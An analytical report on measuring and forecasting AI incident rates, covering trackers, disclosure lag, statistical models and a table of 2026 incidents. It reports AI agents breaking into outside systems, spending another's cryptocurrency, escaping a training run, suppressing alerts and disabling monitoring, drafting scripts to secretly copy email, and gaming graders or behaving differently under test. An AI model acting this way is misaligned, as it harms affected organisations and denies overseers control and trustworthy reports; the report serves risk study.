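| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports and editors' searches | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | News articles sorted by software | 435 in one month at the start of 2026, with an average above 300 over recent months |
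| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | 65 in the first month (to November 12, 2025), 319 in the last (to March 12, 2026), over 300 in July 2026 |

The Observatory had logged more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, according to Eastern Eye. The July figure was almost double June's, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented it as a record. But the Observatory had already logged 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, so July was probably close to the level of late winter, with a dip in between. The count had grown 4.9-fold over the first four months, doubling about every 52 days. Someone who extrapolated that trend in March would have predicted about 2,000 incidents for July, roughly six times the actual number.

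### What makes a count rise

The number of incidents a tracker records can be written as

C = E × r × m × s

where E × r is the actual incident rate (use times incidents per unit of use), m is the chance that an incident becomes public and s is the chance that the tracker finds and accepts it. A 55% rise in C could mean that AI became 55% more dangerous per use, that people used it 55% more, or that editors searched harder.

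The obvious first step is to divide incident counts by AI use. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 700 million in August 2025. Dividing the AI Incident Database's counts by these figures gives 1.17 incidents per million users in 2024 and 0.52 in 2025, a fall of 56%, even though the number of incidents rose sharply. This measure is crude because around half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and ChatGPT's user numbers are a poor guide to how many people make deepfakes with other tools.

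In the Observatory's data, incidents per hour of agent use fell only if use grew more than 4.9-fold over four months that winter. That is possible, since the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose 62% in a single month in autumn 2026, and four such months would make nearly a sevenfold increase. Use among ordinary people may have grown much more slowly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with the rise in posts that passed their initial screening, which was only 1.7-fold. This is some evidence that the rise in incidents was not just a rise in talk about misbehaving AI, but the comparison does not adjust for how much people use AI.

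Media attention affects every tracker. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The stories a tracker picks up also depend on the newspapers it draws on. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that outlets in Israel and India devoted a smaller share of their coverage of AI risks to social, economic and environmental harm than outlets in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Australia. Right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious use, while left-leaning ones reported most on social, economic and environmental risks. Adding more of either kind of outlet to a tracker would change the mix of incidents it records, even if the incidents taking place stayed the same.

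The trackers also influence the coverage they draw on. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, The Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a study. Stories like that can lead more people to look for similar cases and report them.

Editors' effort affects the counts just as much. The editors of the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that much of the work went into finding events they had previously missed, especially in media from outside the English-speaking world. In September the editors added a 2024 knife attack in Zürich and a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a license-plate reader to monitor his wife. By then the incident numbers had risen from 1470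 to 1697 in under five months. This pace is about a third faster than in the spring, but it could reflect more events, more searching or both.

Reporting delays tend to make the latest months in the database look calmer than they were, so an apparent lull may not be real. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that driverless car incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. The curve they fitted to these delays implies that about 59% of incidents appear within a month, 74% within three months and 88% within a year. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 is one day, so the effect differs greatly between types of incident.

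What counts as one incident also varies. After an update in late December 2025, xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to one estimate that TIME cites. A tracker could record all of that as one incident or as thousands. When news about an event continues for more than four days, the OECD monitor's software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The monitor also has an entry called *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which records the Observatory's July statistics as an incident.

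### A forecast for 2030

In January 2026, a team from an AI forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict how many incidents its editors would record in later years. The team assumed that each year's count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean grows by a constant percentage, and that this percentage changed around 2021, when the counts began to climb faster. A standard way to write such a model is

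log λ(year) = a + b × year + c × max(0, year − 2021)

where b sets the growth before 2021 and b + c the growth afterwards. The team gave recent years extra weight and scaled up the incomplete count for 2025 according to the usual monthly pattern. A separate logistic regression divided the total among seven types of risk. The team then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range of outcomes.

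The forecast was that yearly incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030, with the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and system safety failures. That works out to 43% to 62% a year over five years. Incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, so the forecast roughly extends the latest year's growth for another five years.

The team tested the method by training it on earlier data and predicting 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when the count surged, but it did not beat that average in every year. The test is weak support for the method because it covers only three years. The team also used the errors from those years to set the width of its forecast range, so the same years can't show whether the range is right. Finally, the team chose 2021 as the break after seeing the counts rise, while an analyst working in 2021 would have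 had almost no data on the growth that followed.

Random variation hardly matters at this scale. If the expected count in 2030 were 2,000, a Poisson model would put the actual count within about 4% of that figure 90% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the growth lasts. The team assumes the growth continues indefinitely, but acknowledges that it would probably level off once most people who want AI have adopted it.

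The team says it forecasts recorded incidents, not harm, and notes that one person compiled about half of the reports in the database. If that person stopped and nobody took over, the count could drop by as much as half even if incidents were just as frequent. Because the model uses the calendar year and ignores the date of the last incident, even a perfect forecast would be evidence only that the rate changes over time, not that an incident is overdue.

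The Poisson assumption may be wrong. Abraham and colleagues report that the variance in their incident data was 12 to 14 times the mean, but a Poisson distribution has equal variance and mean. Under a Poisson model, the rise from 233 incidents to 362 is more than five standard errors, too large to be chance. If the yearly totals had the ratio of variance to mean that Abraham and colleagues found, the rise would be only about one and a half standard errors.

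However, that figure can't be right for the driverless-car incidents. They averaged about 0.6 a month and never exceeded four, so the variance of the monthly counts can't be more than about 3.4 times the mean. The figure probably describes news reports, which become more frequent after a famous crash. Abraham and colleagues also considered a self-exciting (Hawkes) model but decided they had too little data to fit one reliably.

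### Checking a database against compulsory reports

Driverless cars in California are a rare case where a public incident database can be checked against a fuller record. Companies testing them there must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and also report the miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 driverless-car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

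Monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.12) over the period they shared, when the database had between zero and four incidents a month and the DMV between zero and 22 collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the database could at least reveal the stage a risk had reached. They borrowed the idea from epidemiology, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and a set of rules assigns each month to a phase from the level and recent trend of the count. They applied the same rules to both records and got the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa,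 a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

This is a poor result for anyone who wants to estimate risk from a database, although part of it follows from how the test works. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the rules put those months in "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV record had no months in that phase, so none of the 46 could match. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but it is stronger than a reader would infer from the figure of 0.062. Abraham and colleagues also give the comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

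The two records also cover different kinds of collisions, since the DMV receives reports of minor bumps while journalists write about injuries, deaths and dramatic crashes. A news-based database could miss most collisions and still include nearly every fatal one. For tracking major incidents, coverage of fatal collisions matters more than the correlation.

The test casts more doubt on claims about trends. An algorithm that looks for sudden shifts found five in the DMV record and three in the database, and only two coincided. The database did not show the DMV record's shifts in early 2020 and mid-2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company.

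Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count of incidents was flat while the number per million miles drifted down. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The decline in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so their data don't show that the cars became safer. But without the mileage data, nobody could have known that the flat count was compatible with improvement.

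They argue that knowledgeable people can get more from the database than an algorithm can. They read the reports, set aside Tesla's cars, which human drivers supervised, and identified three moments when exposure to the risk changed: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This seems sensible, but they already knew the industry's history. In a fair test, experts would mark the turning points in a field whose compulsory reports they had not seen.

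No such check exists for most kinds of AI incident. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of stars programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After adjusting for estimated use and public attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But stars measure programmers' interest, and a popular project could be used to make a few deepfakes or millions.

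### Small incidents and large ones

Even if the monthly counts of AI incidents were accurate, their trend might be a poor guide to the risk of major ones, because most of the growth has come from a few kinds of harm. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, according to TIME, and deepfake video now accounts for more incidents than driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. If deepfakes made up half of all incidents and their number doubled, the total would rise by 50%, but the chance that an AI agent disables a power grid would not change.

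Some categories of incident can decline while the total rises. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. But the number of these incidents can still grow while their share falls. If the total rises by 55%, their share has to fall by about 36% before their number goes down.

The Observatory's incidents are closer to the accidents that people worry about. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Fitting a curve to these numbers to estimate when the first 9 will arrive would be a poor way to forecast harm, because the scores hardly measure it. They rate how serious the behavior was and how strong and credible the evidence is. The only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, so an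 agent that deleted a live computer system holding two and a half years of students' work scored no more than 7.

How much harm an agent does also depends on what people let it control. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how someone talked an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund into sending about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger, and how another agent caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business by deleting and rebuilding part of a system. They expect the same tendencies to do far more damage once agents run critical infrastructure. If there are 300 incidents a month and one in 10,000 involves an agent that could cause a disaster, the average gap between disasters is nearly three years. If that share rises to one in 1,000, the gap falls to a little over three months, even if the monthly count stays the same.

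The number of recorded incidents can also rise while the danger falls. A company that investigates every deleted file will record more incidents than one that ignores them, and it will probably fix more of the underlying faults. Small failures are good evidence about large ones only if someone estimates how close each came to disaster, as nuclear regulators do with accident precursors.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the kind of behavior, such as more incidents in which an agent takes several steps and hides them. Such changes would be more informative than the total number of incidents but harder to measure, because they admit that many of their worst cases may be simple incompetence. A screenshot of an agent wiping a disk looks much the same whether the agent misread an instruction or did it deliberately.

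### Tests with a known number of runs

With a test, unlike a collection of posts, the analyst knows how many times nothing went wrong. During AISI's tests in summer 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent. If most of the ten runs came from the same two or three tasks, the uncertainty is larger.

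With a rate like this, people can detect a change without waiting for a disaster. If a later model did the same in 25 of 122 runs of the same test, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. A small test can easily give false reassurance. At a true rate of 8.2%, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Multiplying 8.2% by the number of times people use AI agents is not a reliable way to estimate how many unsanctioned actions occur. If a million agents ran in a day, that rate would produce more than 80,000 unsanctioned actions. The Observatory finds about ten incidents a day. It misses most incidents, since someone has to notice each one, recognize it and post about it on X, but underreporting is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

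The test conditions probably account for much of it. Testers pick difficult tasks, and an agent told to break into computers has more chances to attack the wrong one than an agent that edits spreadsheets. But a test can itself cause an incident. In August, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had conducted a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*.

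Testing can bias the rate in either direction. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat everything it can access as part of the test and behave worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found models that mistook ordinary use for a test and changed their answers. A developer could reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of real agent sessions, with users' consent, and publishing how many it reviewed and how many went wrong.

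### Forecasts that leave out the date of the last incident

Risk modelers start from the ways a disaster could happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into building scenarios, which trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They think both parts are necessary, because people need the estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention, and estimates made without scenarios may leave out the most dangerous route.

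Take a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars of damage. Suppose criminals attempt 40 attacks a year with the help of an AI model, get round its safeguards in 10% of them, manage to break in 5% of the time after that, escape the defenders' attempts to contain them in 10% of those cases, and then do enough damage to reach the threshold in another 10%. The expected rate is

40 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year,

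or one such attack every 500 years. If a new model raises the chance of breaking in from 5% to 20%, the rate quadruples on the day criminals get hold of it. The time since the last attack appears nowhere in the calculation.

The estimate is weak because nobody knows its five inputs well. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12, giving a range from one attack in 6,000 years to one in 43. If all five errors go in the same direction, the factor is 243, and the upper end becomes one attack every two years. The errors might well be related, since someone who underestimates the skill of criminals will probably do so at every step. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies.

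They also object to treating a model's test scores as a measure of risk. A high score on hacking tasks is only one input, because risk also depends on who wants to attack, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves. Published scenarios usually cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do not follow the whole chain from danger to harm. Adding them up would therefore understate the total hazard by an unknown amount.

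Forecasters can also estimate a probability directly, as participants did in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting other events. If the hazard were constant, these answers would imply about 0.16% and 0.03% a year. The estimates are old, since the tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

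A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 5%. The question set no deadline, so the answer does not imply a yearly rate. The question also describes harm far beyond California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The chance of a disaster at or above that threshold must be higher, because it includes all the larger ones, but the 5% figure does not show how much higher.

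The absence of such a catastrophe since 2022 is almost no reason to revise these forecasts, because at the experts' implied rate, the chance of four years without one was more than 99%. An expert who now gives a figure far from 12% must have other reasons, such as what the newer models can do or how well their developers control them.

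## The serious AI incidents of 2026 and when they became known

Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to the catastrophes in those forecasts. But AI agents broke into the systems of real companies during tests, and attackers used an AI tool against the European Commission. The public often found out about such incidents weeks or months later. During this delay, called the disclosure lag, a count of the days since the last incident may be too high.

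| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Public | Harm | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | April to July | By July 30 | July 30 | Copied user data, deleted records, malicious software on real systems | Accident |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | Unclear, perhaps last winter | By September | September | Read a user's personal information | Accident |
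| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorized access | Accident |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | By mid-November | Unauthorized access | Accident |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | Mid-October | An unauthorized payment | Accident |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 9–13 | By July 16 (Hugging Face), July 19–20 (OpenAI) | July 16, with OpenAI's role on July 21 | Access to internal systems and five datasets, and at least three other systems compromised | Accident |
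| OpenAI agent escapes a training run | September 20 | Within minutes | By September 25 | None known | Accident |
| Attack on the European Commission | By October 22 | October 22 | November 19 | Personnel systems reportedly disrupted for over ten days | Misuse |

### What happened and who noticed

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes Anthropic's first three breaches to a third party's misconfigured test environment, which gave Claude models access to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that one model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed, and a third got into unrelated accounts before backing off. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, according to Anadolu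 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. An early version of Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system, tried and failed to abort, and then read one user's personal information. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so this may well have been the earliest break-in in the table and one of the last to become public.

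Google's case in May also began with a badly configured test environment. Tribune Online reports that in July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, which shows that an accident can do harm even when the model doesn't break into anything.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the government, so it is unclear whether this is the Medicare case. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something, and the public learned of it about 110 days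 later.

The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner, partly because the victim noticed it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, and that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19 and announced its agents' part in the attack on July 21.

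The severity of an incident can become known later than the incident itself. The public did not learn until the end of July that the agents had compromised at least four systems (Gibson, 2026, *Rogue AI agent hit at least four targets*). An analyst who counted only incidents that harmed several organizations would have left this attack out of a list made on July 21 but included it nine days later.

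The attack on the European Commission was deliberate. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said staff detected it on October 22 and confirmed it four days later, but the Commission said nothing publicly until Politico reported the attack on November 19. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, relays reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. Regnier said the investigation had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole.

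Regnier denied hiding anything. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* reports his argument that defensive measures work only if they stay out of public view. That is a reasonable argument for a short delay, and the Commission did inform the EU's cybersecurity team and data protection supervisor. But some of the disclosure lag is therefore deliberate and won't disappear as detection improves.

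OpenAI disclosed a later case on November 18. A few weeks before, an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so the case did no harm and was a precursor.

### How wrong was the public count?

If the threshold is unauthorized access to an outsider's system or account, the September training run doesn't count, because the agent only contacted an outside chatbot. For the cases in the table, the time since the last incident then depends on whether you count from the date of the last break-in or the date of the last announcement.

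| Date | Days since the last break-in, as the public knew then | The same, with hindsight | Days since the last disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15 | None known (195 days since January 1) | 2 | None yet |
| October 16 | 95 | 95 | 4 or fewer |
| November 18 | 128 | 27 | 37 or fewer |
| December 4 | 43 | Not yet known | 15 or fewer |

On July 15, two days after the worst AI accident of the year so far, the public could have believed that the first half of the year had been calm. On November 18, someone counting from the attack on Hugging Face would have overestimated the time since the last major incident by 101 days.

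Counting from the last disclosure doesn't avoid either problem. In mid-October it would have suggested a break-in that week, although the news was about events in June. A count based on disclosure can be too long or too short, while one based on dates of occurrence can only shrink as old cases come to light, provided people identify the cases correctly.

The lag also distorts ideas about which incident came first. On August 2, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "the first instance of something quite autonomous doing something like that," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It may have been the first on that scale, but Google's model had entered three companies' systems in May, and some of Anthropic's breaches date from April.

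A short calculation shows how much a lag matters. Suppose incidents arrive at a constant rate λ and each stays secret for a time d. The chance that at least one has already happened without the public knowing is

1 − e^(−λd).

If there are six break-ins a year and each takes 110 days to become known, as in the cryptocurrency case, there is an 84% chance that at least one is still hidden at any given time. The chance is 37% with a lag of 28 days, as in the Commission's case, and 8% with a lag of five days.

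The rule of three also needs a correction for disclosure lag, because the most recent incidents would not yet be in the public record. Six months without a disclosed break-in would normally give an upper bound of six break-ins a year. With a 110-day lag, only about the first 72 days of those months count as evidence, which raises the bound to about 15.

Some incidents may never become public. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. If this is true, the public knew of only about a third. No court has tested the claim, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI replied that it had made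 an "extensive and transparent effort" and that every major AI company has found the same problem.

OpenAI can't disclose incidents it has not detected. It reported in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may therefore get the fewest reports from its monitoring system when it most needs them.

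### Was the rate rising?

A run of serious incidents within a few months makes it natural to think that the rate is rising. If it is, the number of incidents each month, counted by when they occurred, should grow even if nobody searches harder and regardless of what happened the month before. OpenAI wrote in its account of the July attack that many other models, including freely available ones, will soon be about as capable as the ones that carried it out, which is a reason to expect a rising rate.

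The dates do not show a steady rise. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases fall in May or June, and the later cases in the table did little harm, apart from the Commission attack. But a quieter autumn is weak evidence that the systems became safer. After July, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and developers paused some of their work. This reduced exposure, so incidents could have become rarer even if each hour of unrestricted use had become more dangerous. Some of the autumn's incidents may also still be undiscovered.

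The Loss of Control Observatory, the British project that searches posts on X, recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The difference is about 24 incidents over a month. Chance would often produce one that large, so the new peak is not strong evidence that the rate is rising.

### Did the incidents share causes or set one another off?

If incidents share a cause, they should cluster around it and stop when someone removes it. Anthropic's first three breaches fit this pattern well because they came from one badly configured environment. For estimating a rate, they are closer to one event than to three, like the three wrecked reactors at Fukushima. Similar mistakes at Google and Anthropic are not evidence that the two companies used the same contractor, so they don't justify adding Google's case to the cluster.

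ARTEX, a freely available AI hacking tool that its developers released in July, is a clearer shared cause of misuse. According to an FBI notice reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), attackers had used it against organizations around the world since at least August. On November 5, the EU's cybersecurity team warned that it had seen similar activity against the bodies it protects, and Politico reported that the Commission's attackers used the tool. The original copy went offline in October, but other copies remain. If ARTEX explains the attacks, they should stay frequent as long as it works, and the attack on the Commission need not have made the next one more likely.

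Similar models can also fail in similar ways. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in its summer tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. If one model is much more prone to this behavior, releasing it to many users could cause a burst of incidents at unconnected companies.

Incidents are self-exciting, as in a Hawkes process, if each one raises the chance of another. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on how this might happen in training. Bengio argues that when the program grading an agent misses a successful cheat, it rewards the agent, which makes similar cheating more likely. In the hospital data case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the model's behavior as a problem, and it marked some of the model's answers correct.

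This would be a real case of one failure causing another, though unusually, the hazard would rise only while nobody noticed the failures. Cases should multiply within one developer's training runs and decline once the grading improves. The mechanism can't explain why Google's model failed in May unless Google had trained it with the same kind of faulty grading. In that case, the two companies' incidents would share a cause, but neither company's incidents would have triggered the other's.

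### Did one disclosure lead people to look for more?

People also search harder for incidents after a scandal. If that explains the cluster, the announcements should bunch after July 21, while the events should be spread over earlier months. Once developers have worked through the backlog, new announcements should mostly concern recent events.

The timing of the announcements fits this explanation well. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. The company's page listed 19 cases a month later, and California counted 27 public ones a month after that, possibly by a different standard. If disclosures were mistaken for occurrences, OpenAI's incidents would appear to double every four weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement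 with four firms* says the Hugging Face attack "sparked a wave of admissions."

Journalists found some cases before the companies or institutions announced them. Politico did so with the Commission attack. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* covers a case involving a wiki. OpenAI had considered this case similar to misbehavior it had already described, and said that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. Without one, a company can disclose more cases just because it has changed its mind about what is worth disclosing.

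A search can also make a cluster of incidents appear to start where the search period starts. OpenAI's first six reports covered the preceding six months, so they would not have included a similar event from the previous autumn. Deliberate searches also don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. On December 3, OpenAI described using AI agents to look for misbehavior in other models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often misbehavior occurs in the real world.

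Searching for incidents explains why so much bad news came out between July and November, but it did not cause the break-ins. A shared cause accounts for Anthropic's first three breaches, and probably for the spread of attacks with ARTEX. The rate of incidents may well have risen too, since earlier models could do less, but the list of known incidents is poor evidence of an increase.

### How many incidents would it take to tell?

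Researchers in other fields have the same trouble with short records. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, studied how much data it takes to tell a Hawkes process from a Poisson process with a constant rate. They compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each number it can adjust. A lower score is better. Their Hawkes model has four adjustable numbers and their Poisson model has one, so

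AIC(Hawkes) − AIC(Poisson) = 6 − 2G

where G is the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how much better the Hawkes model fits.

The Hawkes model is preferred only if G exceeds 3, which means the data must be at least 20 times as probable under it as under the Poisson model. At the 95% confidence level they used, G must exceed about 6, which makes the data roughly 400 times as probable. Short records rarely provide that much evidence, so the Poisson model tends to be preferred by default, even when events do trigger one another.

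The test used simulated records of 30 events each, ten from a Hawkes process and ten from a Poisson process. A single record was sometimes not enough to choose between the two models. Pooling ten records of the same kind, for a total of 300 events, consistently gave a clear answer. The number of events needed depends on how strongly events trigger one another, so 30 is not a universal minimum.

The same thing happened with real data. The researchers had pain records from 39 patients with sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that causes repeated painful episodes. When they analyzed each record separately, 28 favored the Poisson model. After they pooled patients with similar records, 36 favored the Hawkes model.

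The pooled result may overstate how much one episode of pain triggers the next. If some patients have more pain than others, combining their data can produce apparent clustering, as it did with the air-conditioning units in Boeing jets. The estimated effect of each event also lasted only half a minute to six minutes. Patients were supposed to report their pain once a day, so some of the clusters may be repeated entries for the same episode.

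The table lists eight AI incidents, several without an exact date. A rising rate, a shared tool or a burst of searching could each explain a cluster of incidents, and eight incidents are far too few to decide between them. Pooling data from several companies would help only if their incidents followed the same pattern. Even 300 incidents would not be enough if the analyst had only their dates, because all three explanations produce clusters and would make a constant-rate Poisson model fit badly.

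OpenAI's alleged list of more than 80 incidents would be much more useful if the company published it with each incident's date, discovery date, model and test environment. Analysts could then see whether incidents followed one another within the same environment, and whether they became more frequent before anyone started searching for them.

### The November outages

Blaming AI for an unrelated failure makes the time since the last major AI incident look shorter than it is. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft, online banks, the Federal Aviation Administration and other American services. Many people suspected cyberattacks or too much reliance on AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the outages did not seem to have a single cause. Some came from routine malfunctions or updates to faulty equipment. The institute also points to reports that bots on social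 media spread conspiracy theories blaming AI.

The rumors were no better a guide than the official silence. On November 18, 27 days had passed since the last serious incident. Someone relying on the public record would have counted 128, and someone who accepted the rumors would have counted one.

The Cato Institute opposes heavy regulation of AI, so it has a reason to favor innocent explanations, and it acknowledges that the facts are not yet clear. It attributes the problems at banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid succession of security patches for flaws that AI had discovered. If that is right, it is hard to decide whether the problems count as an AI incident. AI contributed to them, but the flaws already existed, and leaving them unpatched might have caused worse outages. Analysts need a rule for such cases before they happen, or the count will depend on attitudes toward AI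 at the time.

Some of the same caution applies to the Commission attack. Regnier confirmed that it was an "AI generated cyber campaign," but he did not name the tool. Martin notes that the Commission had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, in January and March, and officials have not linked them to this one. Criminals clearly could get into its systems earlier in the year, so AI may have made the October attack faster or cheaper without being what made it possible.

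### Below the reporting threshold

The Hugging Face attack was the most widely discussed AI incident of the year, but officials in California, where OpenAI is based, said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, September 18). This is unsurprising, because the attack killed and injured nobody and did nothing close to catastrophic damage.

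The officials evidently did not think the attack qualified under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers, though it arguably did, as that clause doesn't require harm. Two months after Kara's brief appeared, the state sued OpenAI over the same attack under its laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, so an event that is too small to report can still be serious enough for a lawsuit.

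OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Kara objects that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, and he makes seven proposals.

- Developers should have to report near misses, such as the email scripts that the OpenAI agent never ran.
- The rules should cover models during training, evaluation and internal use, which is where nearly all the accidents in the table happened.
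- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to establish reliably which AI agent was responsible.
- The law should specify what data developers must keep. Without old logs, nobody can go back and find an incident from last January.
- Governments should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers should have to plan repairs, show that they have made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

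The rules on near misses, internal use and data would help most in estimating a hazard, because they would produce a larger record with reliable dates. Legal protection could shorten the disclosure lag, but it might also weaken lawsuits like California's, which are among the few consequences a careless developer now faces. New rules would also cause a jump in reported incidents, which an analyst would have to treat as a change in counting. None of the proposals covers hours of agent use, and without those a better count still wouldn't give a rate per unit of exposure.

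### Which thresholds still have a long quiet interval?

If the threshold for counting an incident is low, there is no quiet interval. A version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from before the July attack lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. At the Observatory's summer rate, incidents were about two hours apart on average.

For accidental break-ins, 144 days had passed by December 4 since the attack on Hugging Face ended. This is a fairly long gap after the spring and early summer, but OpenAI had cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and dozens of cases may remain undisclosed. For misuse that disrupts a public institution, only 43 days had passed since the Commission detected the attack.

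Deaths linked to AI are harder to date. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides or violent crimes. If those claims are accepted, there has been no long interval without such a death, though there may have been one if we count only deaths whose cause a court has established.

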